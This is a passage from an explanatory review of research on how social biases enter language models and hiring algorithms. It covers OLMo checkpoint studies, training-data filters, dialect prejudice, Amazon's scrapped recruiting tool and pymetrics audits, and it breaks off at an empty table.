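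### How much did the base model amplify?

The preprint uses a separate formula for amplification, which subtracts women's share in the text from their share in the output, averages the result over occupations and treats a positive number as amplification. This measures the change in how often women appear, not in how stereotyped the output is. By this formula, the base model "de-amplified" bias while making women scarcer, and Instruct amplified it most in the sciences and engineering, where women were a minority in the text. The preprint's conclusions depart from the formula and describe the base model as amplifying bias.

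Seshadri and colleagues instead measured the change in distance from an even split, leaving out occupations that switched sides. The change in stereotype score is a similar measure, but it includes those occupations. The score rises by 10 points in the base model, falls by 4 in SFT and does not change in Instruct. Only the base model's increase needs explaining, because pretraining rewards copying the text, not exaggerating it.

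Decoding accounts for some of it. The published scores are averages over four decoding settings, only one of which samples words in exact proportion to the model's probabilities. Another setting, a temperature of 0.7, turns a 75–25 split into about 83–17. If a character's gender depends on one word, that setting alone would add about 2 points to the average. Top-p sampling would add a little more in occupations where one gender already had over 90 per cent of the probability.

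The preprint concludes that decoding had minimal practical effect, because decoding and prompt type together explained only 0.7 to 2.7 per cent of the variation in women's share (R²) in its regressions. But R² can be low even when the effect is large, since most of the variation probably lies between occupations such as carpenter and homemaker, which differ greatly under any setting. If women's share has a standard deviation of 25 points across occupations and one decoding setting gives 8 points more than another, each setting lies 4 points from their average. Decoding then contributes a variance of 4² = 16, compared with 25² = 625 from occupations, and explains only 2.5 per cent of the total, even though a difference of 8 points would nearly equal the base model's whole average shift.

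The regressions could also miss opposite shifts in mostly male and mostly female jobs, because these cancel out in an average. To detect them, the researchers would have needed to compare stereotype scores between settings or let the effect of decoding differ by occupation. The four settings also did not include greedy decoding.

A bigger problem is that the researchers counted gender less precisely in the training text than in the output. In a Dolma sentence such as "The surgeon told her that the operation had gone well", "her" refers to the patient, but the researchers' method counts the surgeon as female. In the output, "he" or "she" is more likely to refer to the worker, because the prompt makes the worker the subject of the story.

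This alone can make a model appear to amplify bias. Suppose women are 10 per cent of the workers a text describes in some occupation. Suppose also that 30 per cent of the gendered words near the job title refer to other people, 40 per cent of whom are women. The count would put women's share at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19 per cent. A model that reproduced the true 10 per cent exactly would then appear to have cut women's share by 9 points, about what the preprint reports for the base model. The percentages in this example are invented, and finding the real ones would require checking a sample of Dolma sentences by hand.

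### Does the objection from image generation apply to text?

The mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues found between bare prompts and fuller training captions went beyond gender. For example, training captions containing "president" included the heads of a charity and a local business association, while the generator produced pictures of national leaders when given only the word. When the training captions were used as prompts, the remaining amplification was minimal, averaging 0.68 points.

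That last figure slightly understates the amplification, because it includes captions that stated the person's gender, where the generator only had to follow instructions. For captions that didn't mention gender, the amplification was 2.05 points, still far below the 12.6 points in the original comparison.

The objection also applies, at least in principle, to OLMo's base model. The lists of gendered words include "female" and "woman", so a sentence about "a female plumber" counts towards the text's figure, but no prompt contains such a phrase. As with the captions about mechanics, such sentences could make the occupation look more balanced than it is in sentences that leave gender open. Dolma sentences also contain far more context than a prompt like "The plumber works". Some of the 220 job titles, such as "model", "driver" and "conductor", often refer to something other than a worker.

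The size of the effect may be different in text, where pronouns reveal gender without emphasising it. A language model can also avoid gendered words, while an image generator has to show a person of some apparent gender. The direct test would be to cut off Dolma sentences about an occupation just before the first gendered word and let the base model continue them. If the continuations had the same gender balance as the original sentences, the 10-point rise would come from how the comparison was made. Until someone reports a test like this, the rise is better read as an upper estimate of what pretraining added.

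The objection is much weaker against the result for Instruct. Sentences that single out women in male-dominated jobs raise women's share in the text, which makes a model's output look more male by comparison, but Instruct's output was far more female. The change of prompts may still have contributed, because the base model received unfinished sentences while the tuned versions received requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a/n [occupation]". The difference between the base model and the tuned versions therefore mixes the effects of tuning and of changing the prompts.

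### A newer OLMo and its tuning text

Later evidence casts doubt on whether the male lean of the first OLMo is typical. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to write short narratives about workers in 15 occupations and to fill in missing details such as name and gender. A second model then identified the character's gender. It was correct for 90.5 per cent of the narratives where the prompt had stated the gender.

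In this study, even the base model made women a larger share of workers than they were in the 2025 US labour statistics, in nearly all of the 84 occupations. The fully trained model's odds of producing a female character were 3.14 times those of the base model. If that ratio applied evenly, an occupation at 50 per cent women would rise to about 76 per cent, but one at 5 per cent would rise only to about 14 per cent. Carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women, so the model again added women without removing the stereotypes.

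The two base models differ from the workforce in opposite directions, and the studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. They tested different generations of OLMo, trained on different text. Gadhia and colleagues explicitly invited the model to choose a gender, while the earlier study recorded gender only when it happened to appear in the output. They also identified gender partly from first names, which were not in the earlier study's word lists. They did not count gender references in OLMo 3's pretraining text, so it is unclear whether the base model picked up a female lean from that text.

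Gadhia and colleagues checked the text used for supervised tuning, about 2.1 million pairs of requests and answers. Female words outnumbered male words by 7.7 per cent, or about 52 to 48, but most of the 15 occupations appeared more often with men. They conclude that neither finding explains why tuning made female characters so much more likely.

That conclusion is sound given the figures they had, but it does not rule out the tuning text as a cause. Their classifier labelled workers' gender from the user's request in each pair, whereas supervised tuning usually trains a model to produce only the answers. If the answers contained many stories about female scientists, a count of requests could miss them. The total number of female words is also an imprecise measure, because it includes words such as "queen" and "grandmother" that have little to do with jobs.

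Other comparisons with labour statistics have had mixed results. Gadhia and colleagues cite Kotek, Dockum and Sun, who in 2023 found that models exaggerated stereotypes beyond US workforce figures when deciding which worker an ambiguous pronoun referred to. They also cite Konstantina Timoleon's 2025 thesis, which found that models' stories overrepresented women compared with Swiss figures. The same model could show both patterns. In a pronoun test, the model must choose between two workers, so even a slight preference can decide every answer, whereas in a story it can give any job to a woman.

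### Age in the census, online images and résumés

A model could get the share of women right in every job and still describe women differently from men. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examines age because official statistics record it. The US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women across the workforce, but in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, women appeared younger than men.

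Some of these images show celebrities whose birth dates are public and whose photographs are dated. The women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on the film site IMDb, 5.35 years younger in Google Images and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. Nobody had to guess these ages from faces, but the gaps partly reflect whom the film industry hires. The researchers therefore also searched Google Images for 3,434 ordinary categories, such as "doctor" and "banker", and paid people to sort the faces into seven age brackets. On average, they placed women 0.37 of a bracket younger than men.

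The comparison with the census is coarser than the size of the dataset suggests, because the government figures break age down by gender only for five broad industries. Guilbeault and colleagues therefore could not compare the ages of female and male doctors, for example. They assigned 867 occupations to the five industries and compared age gaps at that level, where the correlation between images and census was 0.13. In sales, production and services, women were older than men in every census year studied, but Google Images showed men as older. This is good evidence that the images misrepresent whole industries, but weak evidence about any particular job.

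To analyse text, the researchers used pairs of sentences that differed only in gender to define a male–female direction in the embeddings of GPT-2 Large, and pairs that differed only in age to define a young–old direction. Across 3,495 social categories, those closer to the male end also tended to be closer to the old end, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other models had similar patterns.

A correlation this high shows that the two associations go together, but it does not give the age gap in years. The analysis also has no separate count of the training text. It uses the embeddings to measure both the online text and the models, so it cannot show whether the models strengthened the link between women and youth or just learned it.

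In June 2024 Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for named applicants in 54 occupations. They chose male and female names that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. In the résumés, applicants with women's names were 1.6 years younger than those with men's names, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 fewer years of relevant experience. When the researchers gave no name and let ChatGPT pick the applicant's gender, the age gap was 1.3 years.

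The workforce has no systematic age difference, so ChatGPT's 1.6-year gap is an exaggeration. It is also well below the gaps of 3.27 to 6.5 years in the celebrity photographs. Those photographs are not GPT-4o mini's training text, so the second comparison only suggests that ChatGPT could exaggerate the age gap in the workforce while showing a smaller one than it learned.

The researchers next asked ChatGPT to score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and age helped men more than women. The coefficient for men's extra benefit was 0.04. If that is in points per year of age, it adds up to about 1.2 points over 30 years. Young women scored higher than young men, so the penalty for women did not apply at every age.

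In this second stage, ChatGPT scored résumés that it had written itself. These differed in experience and probably in much else besides the name, so the stage was not a correspondence audit. The statistical analysis controlled for occupation, name and age, but ChatGPT may have invented better careers for older men in ways that the controls missed. The experiment is strong evidence that ChatGPT writes different histories for men and women, but weaker evidence that it would score identical histories differently.

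ChatGPT reproduced distorted views of age and gender in new résumés, but determining whether it added to them would require access to its training data. Commentators have read more into the results. According to Nature Asia, the sociologist Ana Macanovic wrote in an accompanying article that models actively reproduce such views rather than merely inheriting them. Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* notes that companies' secrecy about training makes it nearly impossible to know exactly where such biases come from, and quotes Guilbeault as calling the causal explanation "likely complex".

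Researchers have also compared text and output for other kinds of bias. *From data to model in bias* (2026) correlated the political leaning of web text with models' responses and found evidence that the leaning carries over. But such a correlation could always be due to mismatched measurements, or to something else in the text that causes both. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by adding a known amount of bias to the training text. *From n-gram to Attention* (2025) reports such an experiment, in which some biases, including one about sexual orientation, grew disproportionately.

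## Experiments on when bias enters and changes during training

Researchers can study when a bias appears by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. They can study whether different text would have prevented the bias by training sets of models that differ in only one respect. Comparing a finished model with its training text cannot answer either question. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, used both methods in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026). They tested more than 780 checkpoints of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. Ten of the models differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training text. Another 25 differed in their data recipe, the mix of text they learned from.

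### Scoring stereotypes in an unfinished model

A model early in pretraining cannot follow instructions, so Yahia and colleagues relied mainly on the probabilities that it gives to ready-made sentences. One test, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,677 pairs such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. Another, StereoSet, usually keeps the group fixed and changes the description, as in a chess player who is Asian or Hispanic. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence gets the higher probability, after an adjustment for length:

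log P(stereotyped) ÷ bytes > log P(other) ÷ bytes

Before training, the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored 57 per cent on gender and 21 per cent on religion, although a score of 50 per cent is supposed to mean no bias. The likely cause is how words split into tokens. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so the formula favours whichever sentence has more letters per token.

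This makes some scores hard to interpret. The religion score rose by 22 points during pretraining to 43 per cent, which still looks like a lean against stereotypes. The rise could mean that the model learned religious stereotypes, or only that the quirk faded as the model learned English. The gender score is clearer because it started above 50 per cent and rose further.

| OLMo 2 1B checkpoint | All CrowS-Pairs | Gender | Race |
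|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1% | 56.9% | 52.6% |
| 10,000 steps (0.5% of pretraining) | 54.9% | 59.7% | 55.5% |
| 40,000 steps (2.1%) | 58.4% | 62.2% | 61.6% |
| 130,000 steps (6.8%) | 58.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.4% |
| End of mid-training | 59.7% | 62.2% | 60.0% |
| After post-training | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% |

(Mid-training is a short extra stage between pretraining and post-training.)

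Yahia and colleagues report that bias rose mainly in the first 130,000 steps, but their scores suggest that most of the rise came by about step 40,000. The model had already read some 84 billion tokens by then.

The model's ability to guess the last word of a passage improved over the same period, and across 40 checkpoints its correlation with the CrowS-Pairs score was 0.90. This is weak evidence of a link, because any two curves that rise quickly and then flatten will correlate. Word counts give better evidence. In a sample of the training text, Yahia and colleagues counted how often each group word appeared within 40 words of the stereotyped term and of its alternative. They turned the counts into pointwise mutual information, which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict:

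PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) ÷ (P(u) × P(v))]

When the stereotyped wording in a pair had the stronger association in the text, the model also tended to assign that pair more stereotyped probabilities, even after adjustment for word frequency and sentence length. The relationship was absent in the untrained model, appeared consistently from step 2,000 and lasted through post-training. This would be expected if the model learns stereotypes and English from the same word patterns.

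### A smaller experiment on Wikipedia

Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues had followed the process more closely in a much smaller model in *The Birth of Bias* (2022). They trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia, going through the text 40 times. At each checkpoint, they trained a simple classifier to tell male words from female words by their embeddings.

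For roughly the first third of the first pass through the training data, no single number in the embeddings reliably marked gender. One number then began to do so, and after about four passes it alone separated male and female words with about 90 per cent accuracy, compared with about 93 per cent for the full embedding. It mainly marked words as female. Information about male words was spread over the other numbers, which fits a habit in English of treating male as the default.

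Occupations moved along this gender dimension at different times. "Nurse", which appeared 783 times in the text, took on a female association earlier than "receptionist", which appeared 66 times. At first, an occupation's frequency was the best predictor of how strongly the network gendered it. Later, the associations correlated at about 0.4 with US labour statistics. A simple count of nearby male and female words in the same text correlated with those statistics at only 0.33, so the network had probably learned from clues that the count missed.

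To test cause and effect, Van der Wal and colleagues also removed the gender dimension from the embeddings and measured whether the network still represented sentences about, for example, a janitor as closer to sentences about a man than to sentences about a woman. Three rounds of removal reduced this bias with little damage to the network's predictions. The method worked much better at the end of training than after the first pass through the training data, presumably because gender had by then become concentrated in one place. But a single round made the embeddings of occupations more male-biased on average, because it mostly removed the marking for female words.

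### How much the seed and the text matter

A model's bias could also depend on the random seed used in training. The ten models with different seeds, all with 410 million parameters, finished with overall CrowS-Pairs scores between 48.8 and 52.8 per cent. Their scores on physical appearance varied far more, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, and Yahia and colleagues take this as a sign that averages can hide large differences. The range is wide partly because CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs about appearance, so it amounts to a difference of 14 pairs. On gender, which has 320 pairs, the range was 4.4 points.

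The 25 data recipes gave a wider range, from 52.0 to 59.8 per cent. The models trained on them were larger, with 1 billion parameters. Yahia and colleagues tested only one seed per recipe, so a difference of a point or two between recipes may be due to chance.

Removing Reddit from one training corpus, Dolma 1.7, made no difference that two bias tests could reliably detect, although people often blame social media for models' prejudices. The CrowS-Pairs score changed from 56.2 to 56.3 per cent and the StereoSet score from 61.0 to 60.4. The gender scores moved closer to 50 on both tests, but the race scores moved in opposite directions. The rest of the web text presumably contains associations similar to those on Reddit.

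Filtering for educational text did seem to lower bias scores. Developers used a classifier to select the most educational 3 per cent of documents in another corpus, DCLM-Baseline. The CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.2 to 52.0 per cent, well beyond the variation between seeds, but the StereoSet score fell only from 61.9 to 60.0. Filters for general quality had no consistent effect, and one raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points on one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 on another. Yahia and colleagues stress how similar the recipes' results are, which is fair for most recipes but understates the effect of the educational filter.

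Choosing text for its point of view has clearer effects. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two existing models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text. Three came from news outlets and three from Reddit, with one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning collection from each source. Before training, they removed posts and articles that a classifier marked as hateful. Afterwards, they measured each model's responses to the 62 statements of the political compass test, which gives scores from −10 to 10 on social and economic questions.

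Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction as the text. Most shifts were small, but the largest moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale after training on left-leaning Reddit text. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64, while news had the larger effect on economic questions. More text and more training passes did not push the model to the extremes.

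Feng and colleagues then trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples for each. The two left-leaning versions averaged 89.9 on abuse of Black people, against 88.4 for the two right-leaning versions. The right-leaning versions did better on abuse of white people, averaging 86.6 against 85.7. The version trained on right-leaning Reddit broke the pattern by doing worst on abuse of men. Since the labelled examples were identical, the differences came from the text the versions had been trained on earlier. A résumé classifier built on a pretrained model could inherit a slant in the same way, even if its own training examples were fair.

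Feng and colleagues describe these results as models reinforcing the polarisation in their training text. But they did not measure the leaning of the text and the models on the same scale, so the experiment shows that a leaning carries over from text to model but does not show whether the model amplifies it.

### What word filters remove

Developers also filter text to remove offensive material, which can itself skew the data. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined C4, a corpus of 156 billion tokens that Google researchers built from a 2019 web crawl. The Google researchers had removed every page containing a word on a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this filter and used a program trained on tweets to estimate each page's dialect.

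| Dialect of the page | Share removed by the word list | Share of the final corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |

The removal rates are very unequal, but they explain only a little of the shortage of African American English. Based on these figures, the dialect would have made up about 0.11 per cent of the corpus without the word list. The rest of the gap must come from what the crawl collected, other filters such as the check for English-language pages, or the dialect program, which may recognise the dialect less well outside tweets.

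The filter was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of removed pages and judged 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. If a filter removes news about same-sex marriage but keeps insults that contain no listed word, the model learns about gay people from a worse selection of text than the web contained.

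The remaining text had biases too. In C4, 73.2 per cent of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 per cent near "Arab". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles. A model trained on C4 favoured Jewish people over Arabs when answering questions such as which of two women was a bad driver. Dodge and colleagues note that they did not show that the text caused the model's bias.

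### What post-training leaves in place

The overall CrowS-Pairs score of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 stayed at 59.7 per cent after post-training, but the model favoured the stereotype in 11 more of the 320 gender pairs and in 19 fewer of the 508 race pairs.

Yahia and colleagues also measured the average difference in log-probability between the two sentences in each pair, because a score that only counts pairs could miss a change in how strongly the model favours one sentence. They compared three small models, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, before and after post-training, on StereoSet items about gender, race and profession. Only three of the nine changes were clearly distinguishable from zero, and all were increases. The lean towards stereotypes grew by 8.1 per cent for gender and 14.1 per cent for profession in OLMo 2, and by 9.7 per cent for profession in Qwen2.5.

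To find out whether post-training changes the internal source of the lean, they used a method called activation patching. Take the sentence "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and its counterpart with "diligent". The researchers first ran both through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. They then repeated the run with random noise added to the embedding of "Italy", which weakens the lean towards "lazy". Finally, they ran the noisy version again but put back one recorded activation at a time, and calculated how much of the lean returned:

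share recovered = (lean after restoring − lean with noise) ÷ (original lean − lean with noise)

The activations that restored the bias were in much the same places before and after post-training. The researchers also swapped activations between the two versions of each model. When they restored the group word's first-layer activation in one version, using the other version's activation rather than its own changed the share of the bias recovered by at most 0.024. They conclude that post-training preserves the representations behind the bias.

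This result is less surprising than it sounds, because post-training had barely changed these models' weights. Their cosine similarity to the original weights was at least 0.987, where 1 means that the two point in exactly the same direction. Activations from the two versions would probably be interchangeable for almost any subject. Also, an activation in the first layer mostly identifies the word, and a model has to represent that a sentence is about Italy whatever it goes on to write.

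The noise also removed only about 40 per cent of OLMo 2's lean towards gender stereotypes. Some of the remainder may come from other clues in the sentence. Some may have nothing to do with the group, for instance if the stereotyped word is more common than its alternative, in which case StereoSet is partly measuring how common words are.

Attempts to remove stereotypes from language models by switching off neurons have had conflicting results. Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, wrote 10,180 fill-in-the-blank prompts based on 1,018 stereotypes and looked for the neurons in BERT models that most affected the answers. Switching off these small sets of neurons substantially reduced stereotyped answers and did little harm to performance on other tasks. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, switched off neurons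 in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 and found almost no effect on the probability of stereotyped text.

The results may differ because the studies chose neurons differently. Voria and colleagues chose neurons for their influence on BERT's own answers. In one experiment, D'Souza chose neurons that helped a separate program tell stereotyped sentences from their opposites. A neuron can carry information that another program can use but have little influence on the model's output.

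### Bias that direct questions miss

Post-training may teach a model to avoid only the most recognisable forms of prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They gave models text in African American English or Standard American English, without stating anyone's race, and had the models judge the speaker. The work later appeared in *Nature*.

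All the models were more likely to match speakers of African American English with lower-prestige jobs, to convict them of a crime and to sentence them to death. Larger models and models trained on human feedback showed less prejudice when race was explicit but more when dialect was the only clue. The tasks were artificial, since no employer chooses a person's occupation from a few lines of text. But a screening tool that reads cover letters or social media posts would receive the same clue, so dialect could act as a proxy for race.

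Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar contrast in assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and in Alpaca, a small model based on one of Meta's. GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests. When a question gave too little information to choose between two people, for example, it correctly said so 98 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues then used a less direct test, adapted from one that psychologists use on people. They gave a model a list of words and told it to write one of two labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each. The bias score is

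bias = [share of Julia's words that are stereotypically female] + [share of Ben's words that are stereotypically male] − 1

The score is 1 if the model assigns all the wedding words to Julia and all the office words to Ben, and 0 if each name gets an even mix of both. Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found bias on 19. In one example, GPT-4 attached "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones.

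That example probably exaggerates prejudice against people. "Black" is also a colour that English has long associated with gloom, and the bias was smaller when the labels were African and European names. The instructions also made the model pick a label for every word, with no neutral option.

In a second test, closer to hiring, the model wrote short profiles of two candidates, one Black and one white, and recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. GPT-4 more often recommended the Black candidate for the secretarial job. On this kind of test, the models also showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, although the bias was weaker and some results, such as a preference for gay candidates, went against the usual prejudice. The bias shrank when Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about one person at a time, because a forced choice between two people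 magnifies a slight preference, as it does in pronoun tests.

Higher scores on the word test were associated with more discriminatory decisions. When the score was one point higher, which is half the full scale, the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its decisions may have stayed consistent with the labels it had just written. GPT-4 also wrote the profiles, so the candidates may have differed in more than race.

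Companies have since replaced all the models that the two studies tested, so neither study establishes how the newest assistants behave. Bai and colleagues repeated part of their work on GPT-4o, then newly released, and found similar biases. Both studies found that larger models had more of the less visible bias, which one measured in dialect judgments and the other in word associations. Greater size alone is therefore unlikely to have removed this bias from newer models, though developers may have removed it by changing their post-training.

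### Why steady scores and changed answers can both be right

The finding that post-training barely changes stereotype scores seems to conflict with two others. Preference training made women the majority in most occupations in OLMo's fiction, and some résumé audits find that assistants favour the applicants whom human employers reject more often. These results come from different models, but a single model could show all of them.

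One reason is that a score based on sentence pairs, like the stereotype score for OLMo's stories, can stay the same while the output shifts towards one group. In an invented example, a test has 50 sentence pairs about mostly male jobs and 50 about mostly female jobs. A base model favours the stereotype in 33 of the first set and 32 of the second, for a score of 65 per cent. Post-training then makes female words more likely everywhere, so the model favours the stereotype in 20 of the pairs about male jobs and 45 of those about female jobs. The score is still 65 per cent, although the model now writes about many more women.

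The tests also cover different subjects. StereoSet's profession items concern the traits people associate with a job, such as a chess player's ethnicity, rather than whether a surgeon in a story is "he" or "she". Neither StereoSet nor CrowS-Pairs has a model choose between applicants. Both score isolated sentences, whereas post-training mostly changes how a model answers questions. A model could give "lazy" a high probability after "Italy is known for being full of" but give an employer who asks about an Italian applicant the careful answer that raters rewarded.

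Yahia and colleagues ran one test that uses the model's own answers, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions called BBQ. Even after post-training, the smaller models mostly favoured particular answer letters, and this habit pushed their bias scores towards zero regardless of what they had learned about social groups. The study's main evidence on post-training therefore comes from sentence probabilities.

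Yahia and colleagues conclude from this evidence that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. That is reasonable if the aim is to remove the associations. But an employer cares more about the model's decisions, which post-training can change a great deal even if the associations remain. However, post-training may change decisions only for the signals its examples covered. For example, an assistant that has learned to treat Black and white names alike might still mark down an applicant whose cover letter is in African American English.

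## Hiring tools trained on past employment decisions

A purpose-built hiring tool learns from data on an employer's past decisions or current staff, so any discrimination by past managers is part of the pattern the tool looks for in new applicants.

### Predicting who gets hired

The outcome a model learns to predict is called the label. Employers want to know who will do the job well, but their files mostly record who got hired, so hiring becomes the label. A model trained on those files estimates P(hired | x), where x is everything in an application, but the employer may read the score as P(does the job well | x). The two differ wherever past managers misjudged people or held one group to a different standard. More records of the same kind do not fix this, since they only make the estimate of the managers' behaviour more precise.

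A hypothetical employer had 500 male and 500 female applicants, and half of each group was qualified. Its managers hired 60 per cent of the qualified men, 40 per cent of the qualified women and 10 per cent of the unqualified applicants of each sex. They hired 300 people in total, 125 of them women.

A model that learned these records perfectly would score qualified men at 0.6, qualified women at 0.4 and everybody else at 0.1, which matches the managers' hiring rates. Suppose the next 1,000 applicants are just like the first, and the employer interviews the 250 with the highest scores. All 250 will be qualified men, even though the managers hired two qualified women for every three qualified men. The cut-off amplifies the bias by turning a difference in probability into an all-or-nothing decision, much as greedy decoding does with pronouns.

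Ordinary testing would not expose the problem. If the developers checked the scores against another batch of the managers' decisions, the model would look accurate, because the managers treated women the same way in that batch.

### Proxies that remain after gender is gone

Deleting gender from the records would solve the problem in this example if nothing else in an application revealed it. In that case, qualified men and women would all score 0.5. Suppose instead that 100 of the 250 qualified women mention a women's organisation and no man does. The managers hired 40 per cent of these women, as they did other qualified women, but they hired 52.5 per cent of the 400 qualified applicants who don't mention such an organisation (150 men and 60 women). The program can therefore predict the managers' decisions more accurately by giving a lower score to anyone who mentions one.

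| What the model can see | Score of qualified men | Score of qualified women who mention a women's organisation | Score of other qualified women | Women among the 250 interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifications and gender | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Qualifications and the organisation | 0.525 | 0.40 | 0.525 | about 94 |
| Qualifications only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | about 125 |

(Where applicants tie, the table assumes that the employer picks among them at random.)

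Removing gender helps a great deal here, but the women who mention the organisation still get no interviews. The managers discriminated against women in general, not members in particular, but the model applies the whole penalty to the women it can identify through their membership.

Even if the developers also delete the organisation, the program can use other proxies, which are common in real applications. Some of these are also relevant to the job. A long break in employment, for example, may predict both that an applicant is a mother and that her technical knowledge is out of date, so deleting it to hide the first would also remove information about the second.

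### No outcomes for the people turned away

The employer could use performance reviews as the label instead, but it has reviews only for the people it hired. In the example, it has none for the 150 qualified women and 100 qualified men it didn't hire.

Performance records that cover only the people hired can mislead a model even if every review is fair. Suppose the managers judged qualifications in interviews but didn't record their judgments, so the model is trained only on gender and later performance. Of the 175 men they hired, 150 (86 per cent) were qualified, compared with 100 of the 125 women (80 per cent). The model would learn that women perform worse, although exactly half the applicants of each sex were qualified.

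The error can also go the other way. If the managers had hired only 5 per cent of the unqualified women, about 89 per cent of the women they hired would have been qualified, and women would look better than men. An employer cannot tell which case applies by reviewing hired staff, because that depends on the people the managers rejected.

An employer can learn how the kinds of applicants it usually rejects would perform by hiring some of them. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, discuss this as a trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Hiring familiar types of candidate is safer in the short term, while hiring unfamiliar types produces information that could improve later decisions. Hedden and Raghavan argue that if all firms used one algorithm, it would tend to favour the familiar types.

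### Amazon's experimental recruiting tool

Amazon built the best-known tool of this kind. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes the project based on accounts from five people familiar with it. A team in Edinburgh began building programs in 2014 to rate candidates from one to five stars. It made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés covered ten years, and most came from men.

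By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system treated men and women differently for software and other technical jobs. It penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. The models gave little weight to skills that most technical applicants shared, such as knowing various programming languages, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, including "executed" and "captured".

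Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found. But Dastin's sources said the programs could still find other discriminatory ways to sort people. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people and its results were close to random.

Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". It did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

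The public account leaves out most of what a researcher would need. The sources did not name the two colleges, and the article does not give the size of the penalty or the number of women affected. It is also unclear what the models were trained to favor. If they were trained to distinguish hired applicants from rejected ones, a penalty for "women's" suggests that Amazon's managers had been less likely to hire women who used the word than otherwise similar applicants. But if the models were trained to find résumés resembling those already on file, the word could have counted against applicants because few women had applied, even if managers had treated every applicant fairly.

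Goodman leans towards the second explanation in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union. She argues that a tool that picks résumés similar to those in its training set will almost certainly reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce. Under either explanation, the tool relied on a proxy. The case doesn't show whether the tool was more biased than Amazon's recruiters, because nobody has published selection rates for either.

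### Four million applications to one vendor's clients

Much better evidence comes from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for other firms with short online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

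Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, planning, trust and willingness to take risks. Each client chose at least 50 current employees in the role, who also played the games. Pymetrics then trained a model for that client to distinguish these employees from random profiles in its database.

The label here is being one of the chosen employees. Let f_E(x) be how common a pattern of play x is among those employees, and f_D(x) how common it is in the database. If training gives both sets equal weight, the ideal score is

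score(x) = f_E(x) ÷ [f_E(x) + f_D(x)]

The score is above 0.5 when the pattern is more typical of the employees than of the database. It measures likely performance only to the extent that the employer picked employees who perform well and the games capture why they do.

Applicants who scored above 0.5 got a recommendation, and 41.8 per cent of applications did not score high enough. The researchers treat these applications as rejected because each position drew an average of 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read. However, the researchers did not see the employers' final decisions, and clients used the scores in different ways.

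Earlier research by pymetrics pooled all the applications and found no disparity large enough to fail the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from pooled data. The models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The researchers then separately tested each position that had at least 30 applicants who had reported their race.

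| | Asian | Black | Hispanic or Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
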